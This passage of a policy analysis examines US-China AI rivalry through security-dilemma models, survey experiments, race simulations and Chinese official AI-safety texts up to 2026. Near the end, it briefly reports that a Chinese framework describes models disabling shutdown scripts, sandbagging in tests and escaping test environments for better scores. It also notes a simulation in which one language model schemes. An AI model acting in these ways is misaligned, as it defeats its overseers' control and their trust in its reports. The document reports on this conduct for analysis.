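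The formula also shows how pressure on a security-seeking China can work or fail. With the payoffs above, Beijing cooperates if it puts the chance of American good faith above 0.4. If American pressure makes a race worse for China and lowers its *c* from 4 to 3, the threshold drops to 0.25, so China needs less trust to cooperate. But pressure is also evidence about American intentions. If it cuts Beijing's trust from 0.5 to 0.3, China still cooperates, but if it cuts trust to 0.2, China competes. Pressure might also leave China more exposed if it held back alone. If *d* also fell from 2 to −1, the threshold would rise to 0.57, and China would compete even if its trust stayed at 0.5.

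Jervis gives a similar warning without a formal model. He argues that unless a state can make mutual competition the worst outcome for its rival, coercion will probably fail in the short run because the rival can refuse to cooperate. Coercion is also dangerous in the long run because the rival is likely to decide that the state is aggressive.

In this simple model, an expansionist China always competes, so pressure can weaken it but not deter it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore treat deterrence separately, as a game in which one side is tempted to attack and the other threatens to retaliate. The threat gives the rival a reason to behave well only if doing so lets it avoid punishment. The chip controls may well slow a Chinese military build-up, but they do little to deter carelessness about AI, because Washington has not offered to relax them if China becomes more careful.

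If a race is dangerous enough, mutual competition may become even worse than being exploited. Jervis notes that the Stag Hunt then turns into Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way. An American who told Beijing that the United States would race regardless might then be bargaining rather than describing a plan. The threshold formula takes as given how bad each outcome would be if AI threatened both countries, so those values have to be estimated separately.

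### What a build-up reveals

A government has to get its estimate of *p* from somewhere, and it usually looks at what the rival does. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 0.5 chance that China is expansionist. She also thinks that an expansionist China would build up its AI and its armed forces with probability 0.9, and a security-seeking China with probability 0.3. China builds up. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that it is expansionist is now

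(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

But suppose that American pressure has frightened China, so that even a security-seeking China would now build up with probability 0.8. The correct answer becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The build-up is almost no evidence of whether China is trustworthy, because either kind of China would very likely have done it. If the official still uses 0.3, she is ignoring her own country's effect on China. With the trust threshold of 0.4 from the earlier example, this error alone changes her policy. She puts the chance that China is trustworthy at 0.25 and competes, but she would have cooperated if she had used the correct figure of 0.47.

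The error grows if repeated. The table shows the estimated chance that China is expansionist after each new build-up, assuming each is separate evidence.

| Build-ups seen | Ignoring American pressure | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Two | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.96 | 0.59 |

After three rounds, an official who ignores the effect of American pressure is almost certain that China is expansionist, while one who sees the same events but allows for that effect is only a little more worried than at the start. Americans could therefore take China's response as proof that they were right, which is the last link of the feedback claim, without anyone being stupid or dishonest.

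Pressure also makes Chinese restraint less informative. If China does not build up, the official's estimate should fall from 0.5 to about 0.13 when there has been no pressure, but only to 0.33 when there has. In this example, a government that keeps up the pressure learns less about its rival whether or not the rival builds up.

American officials have made this error in public. When the Senate was considering the NATO treaty in 1949, Dean Acheson testified that it was aimed only at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally concluded that a country with no plans to attack anyone had no reason to fear it. Acheson agreed, and said that any nation which complained should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." In the terms of the example, they assumed the chance that an innocent Soviet Union would object was close to zero, so they treated any objection as proof of guilt.

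The opposite mistake is just as possible. Jervis thinks that British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the danger of spirals, partly because of how they understood the First World War, that they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. In effect, they used 0.8 where they should have used 0.3. An American who explained every Chinese weapon as a response to American policy would be making the same mistake.

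The size of a build-up can help separate the two cases. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack it successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. He was right to be suspicious. But Jervis adds that governments tend to underestimate how threatening they look, so they often think a rival has more weapons than it needs when the rival doesn't think so.

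### Whether peaceful states often spiral

In all these models, two states that both want only safety can end up in a spiral. How common such spirals are affects what Washington should conclude when relations with China get worse.

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, widened Jervis's contrast in a 1992 article, arguing that a state may be both expansionist and insecure, in which case threats frighten it and concessions tempt it. Besides affecting a rival's fear, military policy changes what the rival believes about one's own aims and can strengthen one side in the rival's domestic arguments. A hard American line could therefore deter Chinese leaders from a particular act while helping officials in Beijing who have always called America an enemy.

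In Kydd's models, states are unsure how their rivals see them as well as what their rivals want. He found that two security-seeking states can rationally spiral into conflict, but that such "tragic" spirals are probably a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. States with reasonably good information usually recognise a security-seeking rival, so most lasting conflicts involve at least one state that wants more than security. Kydd interpreted the start of the Cold War this way, with an initially trusting United States facing a suspicious and possibly expansionist Soviet Union.

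This result supports the view of American hawks. If tragic spirals are rare, a long and bitter rivalry with China is some evidence that China, or the United States, wants more than security.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky doubt that the result holds when two states meet again and again. In their repeated game, one state moves first, the other gets an impression of the move that may be wrong, and then replies. What happens in the long run depends on who knows about the mistakes:

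- If both sides know when one of them has misread a move, two peaceful states eventually recognise each other and settle into cooperation.
- If they don't know, a single misreading can start a long conflict or even a permanent one. A state that meant to cooperate sees only an unprovoked attack.
- If memories are short, long periods of peace can alternate with recurrent conflict.

Tragic conflict can remain fairly likely in this game even as the chance of any single misreading shrinks towards zero.

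The United States and China seem closer to the second case than the first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the House, which most Americans thought consistent with existing policy but China treated as a serious escalation. The chip controls have produced a similar split. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said in 2023 that they were not designed to stifle China's economic modernisation, while one American critic thought they were meant to stop China from becoming an advanced economic peer. If Washington thinks it has signalled a narrow military aim but Beijing sees a broad economic one, each will misunderstand the other's next move.

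However, the repeated game is highly simplified. Its players care only about the present round, and its expansionist states always compete, whereas a real expansionist government might cooperate for years if that served its interests. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that Kydd's reassuring conclusion does not hold in general, but they do not show that the US-China rivalry is a tragic spiral.

### Where AI fits

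Offensive and defensive uses of AI are about as hard to tell apart as anything Jervis considered. The same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a system that helps plan air strikes, so an outsider learns little about their use by counting them. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kot (2025) uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones.

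Kot argues that the answer depends on the country as well as on the technology. It matters how closely civilian and military industry work together and how far private companies have to serve the state, since a company that can't refuse the government may have to hand over its civilian work. Since the 1990s Washington had generally approved exports of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help its armed forces. As Xi Jinping drew companies, universities and the military closer together, American officials found it harder to tell who the final user would be, and they moved towards restricting whole technologies for all of China.

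This account explains how officials could sincerely say they were worried about the Chinese military and still impose controls that hit the civilian economy. They no longer believed they could separate the two. On this account, China also bears some responsibility for the outcome. Military-civil fusion may have been a defensive policy, but it removed one of the few ways Beijing could have shown that a chip order was harmless.

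Kot warns that the thesis rests on a single case and risks drawing too sharp a line between a free-market America and a state-run China. The Pentagon's contracts with Palantir and Scale AI certainly blur that line, and Beijing might reasonably wonder how civilian the American AI industry is. American controls could also add to the uncertainty that prompted them, because Chinese companies that can no longer buy chips abroad may come to rely on the state for them, which would make those companies harder to classify.

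The advantage of being first is the other large unknown. *A Reshaped World?*, a text by scholars at Huaqiao University in China that the American think tank CSIS translated, argues that leadership in AI will be pivotal to the distribution of world power because of its effects on productivity, technical standards and control of information. Americans have a similar worry. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks put America's lead over China at only six to nine months in June 2026, and that officials feared Chinese use of AI in surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. Others told Axios that good benchmark scores did not mean China had solved its shortage of computing power.

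A large advantage for the leader changes two of the payoffs in the trust formula. It raises *b*, because racing ahead of a rival that holds back brings a great prize, and it lowers *d*, because being left behind could be a disaster. If *b* rises from 7 to 9 and *d* falls from 2 to −5 in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The argument between hawks and doves over China's type then hardly matters, since even someone 80 per cent sure that China sought security would want to race.

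Being able to see the rival's choice before it is too late to respond makes an enormous difference. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sequential game, a security-seeking state that moves second copies what it thinks it has seen. The first mover then has no hope of exploiting it, so *b* drops out of the calculation, and the first mover should cooperate if

*p* > (*c* − *d*) / ((1 − *m*)(*a* − *d*))

where *m* is the chance that the rival mistakes cooperation for competition. With the same high stakes and no mistakes, the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.9. If the rival misreads a third of cooperative moves, it is back at 0.9.

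AI development is hard to observe from outside. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good systems that it has not released. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that misreadings are more common where activity is covert, as in cyber operations, and secret training of AI models seems similar. Copying the rival's move is useful only if the follower has time to catch up. A follower six months behind would have plenty of time if AI brings steady gains, but might have none if the first very capable system could be used to stop all the others.

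Nobody knows which of these is true. But leaders who believe that the first mover wins will act on that belief even if it is wrong, as they did in 1914.

Such a process can start even if neither government is hostile. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the success of OpenAI's chatbot alarmed Beijing. Chinese leaders worried about falling behind and about a technology that might undermine the Communist Party's ideology and hold on power. They regulated generative AI to protect stability at home and pushed to improve China's own systems. Then the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Americans.

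Zeng's case fits the security dilemma but only partly supports the feedback claim. Beijing was frightened by a commercial product, not by an American policy that treated China as hostile, so a friendlier American policy would not have removed the cause. Fear also led Beijing to adopt new rules as well as move faster, although rules meant to protect the Party from chatbots do not necessarily protect anyone from misalignment.

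A commentary in China-US Focus argues that "security dilemma" is too charitable a description of US-China competition in military AI, because both countries want more than to preserve the status quo and neither is willing to look weak. If that is right, both are closer to Glaser's mixed type, which is expansionist as well as insecure. Better information would then reduce some of their fears but would not resolve their disagreements.

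### Acting on guesses about intentions

Many realists think that governments should not bet their safety on estimates like these. One of them, John Mearsheimer, starts from the assumption that "states can never be certain about other states' intentions". Even a correct judgement can go out of date when leaders change. On this view, it would be safer to prepare for what China could do with advanced AI. The advice is persuasive if losing the lead would be irreversible, because a government that had wrongly trusted China could not correct the mistake.

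But a government that ignores intentions is still guessing at them, because it acts as though *p* were zero. This does little harm when *c* − *d* is huge and *a* − *b* is tiny, as they would be if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. Otherwise it can do a lot of harm. Jervis argues that when a state reacts quickly and severely to a rival's arms, the money it spends matters less than the cooperation it gives up and the greater danger of needless arms races and wars. Mearsheimer would not really deny this. He calls great-power politics a tragedy because competition can force conflict on states that would rather live in peace.

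Governments can also learn something about each other's intentions, sometimes just by talking. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) discusses an exchange in 1876, when Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately and delicately that it could not promise to stay neutral. Germany had spent nothing and staked no public reputation, but from then on Russia expected it to support Austria.

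Trager explains this by the risk Germany ran in warning Russia, which might have responded by arming or looking for other allies. A Germany that cared little about Austria would therefore have kept quiet. He compares the situation to a job interview in which the better-paid post is for a pilot. An applicant who has never flown has good reason not to claim he can, since he might have to fly the plane. In Trager's model, a state determined to fight may also hide this in order to catch its enemy unprepared, and war can follow even though an honest threat would have prevented it.

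Threats are easier to believe than assurances, because an expansionist state risks little by claiming to be peaceful and may gain a good deal if others relax. This applies equally to American assurances that the chip controls are aimed only at the Chinese military and to Chinese declarations about AI safety.

Costly signals can build trust when assurances can't. In Kydd's two-round version of the trust game, a security-seeking state may find it worthwhile to cooperate in the first round even if its trust is below the usual threshold. By taking that risk, it learns what kind of rival it has, and if the rival also cooperates, both can continue to cooperate. Kydd thought Mikhail Gorbachev ended the Cold War in much this way, by making concessions in Europe, often unilaterally, that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have made.

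A costly signal still has to leave a security-seeking state able to protect itself. Gorbachev could pull back troops and keep his nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union would have survived if the West had turned out to be hostile. A country that paused its most advanced AI work would be similarly protected only if it could catch up afterwards.

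## Experiments, simulations and surveys: how each side reads the other

Formal models of trust assume that states draw sensible conclusions from what a rival does. Researchers have tested whether people do this, using survey experiments in the United States and China and games that simulate a race to advanced AI. Pollsters have also asked Chinese citizens about the United States and about AI. Most of this evidence bears on two links of the feedback claim: whether American policy makes China feel threatened, and whether Americans then take China's response as proof that they were right.

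### Survey experiments in China and the United States

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people different versions of the same questions, so a clear difference between the groups' answers should come from the wording. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching experiments in China and the United States, asking each public about the other country. They looked for security-dilemma thinking, the failure to see how one's own country's defensive actions look to the rival. They also tested a popular remedy, taking the rival's point of view.

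Security-dilemma thinking appeared in both publics and was stronger among the Chinese respondents. Considering the rival's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often led them towards escalation instead of cooperation. The University of Hong Kong's summary of the paper adds that perspective-taking can backfire when people feel their identity or goals are under threat.

Trying to imagine how the other side sees things can easily strengthen a person's existing beliefs about that side, because she has only those beliefs to work from. For example, an American who thinks China is hostile might try to imagine how the chip controls look from Beijing. She might decide that Beijing is frightened and would welcome reassurance, but she might also decide that Beijing is furious and planning to retaliate, and that America should prepare for it.

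The experiments support the spiral model's account of how people misread each other, but they don't support the hope that empathy will fix it. They concern the US-China rivalry in general, so they don't show how people would read a rival's AI programme. A statistically significant effect can also be small. Chinese respondents may have censored themselves. If they did so equally whichever version they saw, comparisons between versions are still sound, but comparisons between Chinese and American respondents are less reliable. Self-censorship may also have differed between versions, because a prompt to see America's side might make a cautious person in China more eager to sound loyal.

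Empathy seems to help more when the question is about a shared problem. Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, asked Americans about cooperating with China or India on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation, and asked some of them to consider the issue from the perspective of the other country's leader. This prompt changed attitudes only among people with weak party loyalties, regardless of country or issue. The Journal of Politics blog reports a fairly large shift in support for a treaty among independents and moderate Republicans. AI is both a shared danger and an area of military rivalry, so whether empathy helps may depend on which of the two people have in mind.

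Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried four other remedies in both countries, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider one of the following:

- whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart
- the two countries' economic dependence on each other
- nuclear weapons
- the fact that the security dilemma affects both sides

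None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. The first is one of Jervis's two conditions for escaping the security dilemma, but the result is only weak evidence against his theory. A reminder in a questionnaire gives people no new information, so it is a weak test of how they would respond to real changes in weapons or trade.

An older study suggests how American pressure could make Chinese concessions harder. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) reports a 2015 experiment on how people in China would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader cited the cost of conflict to China's development, appealed to the country's peaceful identity, accepted United Nations mediation, or promised economic sanctions instead of force. It fell below the baseline when he backed down after American military threats,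 especially among nationalists and hawks.

A Chinese leader might similarly find it easier to defend limits on AI as good for China than as something Washington had forced on him. The comparison is loose, because few people feel as strongly about AI safety rules as they do about territory. The comparison also matters only if Chinese leaders care what the public thinks, which Quek and Johnston assume but do not test.

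### Whether leaders think like the public

Researchers can't run survey experiments on the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership, but experiments on the public are some evidence about how officials in general respond. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. We can't use these experiments to predict what Xi Jinping or an American president will decide, because an average is a poor guide to one person with secret intelligence and strong personal views.

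Leaders also disagree about what a signal means. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested costly signals on members of Israel's parliament. The signals worked, but how credible they seemed depended more on the politicians' general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. If American officials are similar, a hawk and a dove could draw different conclusions from the same Chinese pause in AI development.

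Committees don't necessarily correct such errors. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less in response to new information. Resolve is different from hostility, but if the pattern carries over, a group of advisers who start out thinking China is determined to race will be slow to notice if it stops.

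People who decide in haste probably lean towards the deterrence model. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey of thinking styles, a large analysis of texts from Cold War officials, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. Intuition tended to favour standing firm and retaliating, while careful thought tended to favour diplomacy. They don't conclude that the intuition is foolish, and suggest it may have served people well in the past. But an official with an hour to respond to a reported Chinese breakthrough is more likely to stand firm than one with a month.

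In experiments in the United States and China, Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* found that feeling their state was powerful made people see more threats, because it led them to rely on gut feelings and prior beliefs. This gives American officials reason to doubt that a big lead in AI would make the country feel secure.

Culture might make Americans especially likely to ignore their own effect on China. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, Abbe (2026) reviews evidence that Americans tend to attribute ambiguous behaviour to a person's lasting character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes.

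This seems at odds with the finding that security-dilemma thinking is stronger in China. Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though American views may be catching up. Being good at understanding people in general evidently doesn't prevent someone from distrusting a particular rival. Abbe advises looking for evidence of what the rival thinks and checking one's assumptions against it, because imagining the rival's view can make matters worse when the sense of threat is already high.

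### Acting out an AI race

Surveys record what people say about a rival, whereas in a game they have to act while the rival is acting too. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they helped design and run. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI research capacity, and may keep either choice secret. A facilitator then determines what happens.

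The teams are heading towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players, who included students, think-tank staff, insurers and employees of AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 games had a player who was working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Twenty-one games were in Britain, seven were in the United States and eight were fully remote. None of the others was in China.

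Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly use words, not exact counts, to report how often things happened. They describe races as normal and lasting cooperation as rare.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced through companies that they funded or supported | Most games |
| The two governments competed directly | A large minority |
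| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| Players agreed to slow down or build the system jointly | A few games, usually with at least one side cheating |
| A team about to deploy waited because of safety worries | Never |

The last result is striking because facilitators offered the choice to wait in almost every game and many players knew a lot about AI risk. The rules may partly explain it, since a team that waits on the last turn may have no later chance to win, whereas real governments go on dealing with each other. Players did sometimes agree to pause before anyone was close to the most advanced systems, and those games often went better.

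Attacks by the side that was behind fit the security dilemma well. The losing team could see the winner's new AI as a threat to its existence if the two sides had no agreement on how each country would be treated afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a promise to let both democratic and non-democratic governments survive was critical when only one system would dominate. Such a promise would be hard to enforce once one side had the system.

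In some games, China attacked partly because American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety, whereas the usual American worry is that China will be careless. Players generally portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and both as more careful than the companies.

These portrayals are poor evidence about Beijing, since most players were American or European and felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles. They show what Westerners interested in AI safety expect of China, and such people may expect more caution than its leaders would show. The facilitators designed the game so that companies would race unless governments stopped them, and they also judged the players' actions and wrote the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from three people's memories. The game is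 therefore better evidence of how a race could go wrong than of how likely that is.

A newer kind of simulation has no human players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. It describes Claude's management of escalation as similar to sophisticated human behaviour, GPT as prone to wishful thinking, and Gemini as prone to scheming. Such a simulation is easy to repeat under different conditions, so it is useful for finding ways a crisis might escalate. But if the choice of model changes how the crisis goes, a run is at least as informative about the model as about the governments it is playing.

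### What people in China say about America and AI

The *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found that Chinese respondents believed the United States was trying to contain China's development. They still supported economic and trade cooperation and thought trade benefited both countries. Michigan Public (2025) reports similar results from a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center. Most respondents did not see the United States as a friend, and they ranked American economic competition and a possible conflict with Washington over Taiwan as the top two threats. They nevertheless favoured a nuanced approach to Washington.

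The feedback claim would predict this combination of feeling threatened and wanting to cooperate. But the surveys don't isolate the effect of American AI policy. Respondents' views could come from tariffs, Taiwan or Chinese state media, and might have been the same without chip controls.

Views of AI are much more positive in China than in the United States. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI was more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. The South China Morning Post (2026) reports a University College London survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job. *China's Last Bus* cautions against taking this enthusiasm at face value, because people who lived through the mass layoffs of the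 1990s may embrace AI for fear of being left behind.

Some of the most direct evidence on attitudes to catastrophic risk comes from students. In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, conducted around the time of the Communist Party's Third Plenum in 2024, 60.7 per cent of respondents said AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. About 26 per cent thought it would be, whatever the level of cooperation. According to the Jamestown Foundation's account of the survey, students strongly supported regulation but ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

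Existential risk came third when students ranked their worries about AI, after surveillance and misinformation. This is compatible with the other ranking, which compares AI with other dangers to humanity. If Chinese officials share the students' doubts about misalignment, their lack of urgency might have little to do with American hostility. But students don't set policy, and their views may have changed as AI systems have improved since 2024.

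In polls, Americans have been more willing than Chinese respondents to pause AI development. The student survey cites a YouGov poll in which 58 to 61 per cent of Americans, depending on the wording, supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development. When the Center for Long-Term AI asked a Chinese sample a similar question, only 27.4 per cent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yet the American government did not impose a pause, so public support for one is a poor guide to policy even in a democracy.

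Not all Americans care about winning the race, either. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 22 per cent said it was not too important, or not at all important, for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

Self-censorship is a bigger problem for ordinary polls than for experiments, because polls have no second version of the question with which to compare answers. The Chinese government promotes AI and often accuses Washington of containment, so enthusiasm for AI and suspicion of America are both safe answers. Criticising the government's own use of AI is riskier, so it is notable that the students ranked surveillance as their top worry.

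## Official texts: Chinese language on AI safety since October 2022

Polls are a poor guide to what China's leaders think about AI risk, but the leaders have published a good deal about it. Their language has become stronger and more specific since October 2022. If American pressure had silenced their concern, the language should have weakened after each new round of chip controls. It also became stronger after Washington loosened the controls, so something other than American chip policy probably drove most of the change.

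### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A chatbot that escapes its developers' control is an *anquan* problem, and so is one that criticises the Communist Party or depends on chips that Washington might cut off. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't show which one an official meant.

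Translators must choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices differ. After a meeting that Xi Jinping chaired on 30 May 2023, The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* reported a call for better "security governance" of internet data and AI. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translates what seems to be the same statement as a call for better "AI safety governance". "Security" is probably closer to what Xi meant, because the meeting also discussed safeguarding "political security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023). In Chinese usage, that phrase means the Party's hold on power.

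Even official English texts vary in their use of "safety" and "security". The Chinese standards committee TC260 calls its main document on the subject the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security" for the same document. Xi (2026) asks for AI that is "secure and controllable" in one passage of *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

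A count of *anquan* in official texts therefore can't measure concern about misalignment. It would rise if Beijing tightened censorship, worried about hackers or resented the chip controls. It could also miss a real change if senior leaders now use their old phrases about misalignment. Sheehan notes that they spent years promising AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", apparently thinking of national security and sovereign control.

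"Controllable" is also ambiguous. Xi has called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, meaning one that China can run without foreign suppliers. Narrower language about people keeping control of AI, or about systems that evade shutdown or improve themselves, is more reliable evidence of concern about AI safety.

### From ChatGPT to the first safety framework

Some of that narrower language is older than the chip controls. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued six non-binding ethical norms for AI, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". That same year Wen Gao, a computer scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper about AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass people. He and his co-authors thought the result would "inevitably be catastrophic"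 without enough countermeasures.

China's first two binding AI rules covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan explains that the "safety/security evaluations" they required were meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect some economic and social rights.

In late April 2023, in its first major statement after the October 2022 controls, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to general artificial intelligence, build an "innovation ecosystem" for it and prevent risks. Jiang and Feng, of the South China Morning Post, reported this as the Politburo's first mention of AGI and linked it to the success of ChatGPT. Heide warns that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the leaders may not have been thinking about AGI.

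The Beijing city government followed with two plans for building large AI models. Its officials called their need for computing power "urgent", and Heide thinks American controls had probably made the shortage worse. The officials planned to subsidise and pool computing power. Despite the shortage, they also wanted independent tests of AI models and more research on "intent alignment", meaning AI that does what people intend.

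In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued binding rules for generative AI services. Like the two earlier sets of rules, they arose from concern about online content.

The United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and Xi presented his Global AI Governance Initiative the next day. The initiative includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", so China's top leader was now backing a phrase from a ministry committee. About two weeks later, a Chinese vice-minister attended Britain's AI Safety Summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised risks from the most advanced AI and the need to cooperate on them. Neither text imposed binding rules on developers. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had often worried about being left out of international rule-making, which would have been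 reason enough to sign.

The Party's leaders went further in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting that produces a plan for economic and social policy roughly every five years. Their decision called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The context helps clarify the meaning of *anquan* here, because the sentence follows items on food and drug safety and on biosecurity, in a passage about large dangers to the public, and AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. Later commentary was less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". A plenum decision sets out what officials should build but does not by itself impose duties on companies.

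TC260 published the first version of its framework in September 2024. The English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025) lists "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" among the principles. The next principle makes preventing safety risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". The framework does not explain which should give way if the two conflict.

### Stronger language in 2025 and 2026

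In April 2025 Washington in effect banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Later that month Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. Paul Triolo, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, describes such sessions as a chance for Xi to show an industry where he wants it to go.

According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi urged China to "win superiority" in AI and to master high-end chips. He also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for faster law-making and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Xinhua's account does not specify which risks he meant.

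On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released *Winning the Race*, China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan was a diplomatic programme that did not legally bind developers. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes it as a promise to guide AI's safe development worldwide. The United States had just softened its policy by reversing the H20 ban.

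In September 2025 TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it with the first version and find much more about catastrophic risks:

- Extremists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so developers should keep sensitive material out of the training data.
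- Criminals could turn freely available models into malicious ones, and a flaw in one such model could spread to every system that developers build on it.
- People should keep the final decision at critical stages. A new appendix puts this principle first, and the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

None of this was binding. The following month China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, monitoring risks and supervising safety. Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, later cited the inclusion of AI in national cybersecurity rules as evidence that China takes the issue seriously. The article has the force of law, but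 it is so general that a company could build a system it can't control without violating it.

Chinese regulators became more specific in May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first in the world.

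Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. His speech again had no legal force, but he asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a complaint about American controls.

The most detailed text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came two months later. It says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will go beyond what they can predict and control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to get a better score. It also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic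 risks.

These texts still call innovation the first priority and recommend regulatory "sandboxes" that leave room for mistakes. They list export controls among AI's inherent risks, because certain countries could cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, notes that an appendix on trustworthy AI adds respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

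### Did the language weaken after American controls?

The table pairs the main changes in American chip policy with the next important Chinese text.

| American move | Chinese text | Language on risk and control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first chip controls | April 2023: Politburo statement | First mention of general AI, with a brief call to prevent risks |
| October 2023: tighter controls | October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative | Stronger: Xi himself endorses human control |
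| December 2024 to April 2025: more controls, then the H20 ban | April 2025: Politburo study session | Stronger: "unprecedented" risks, early warning, emergency response |
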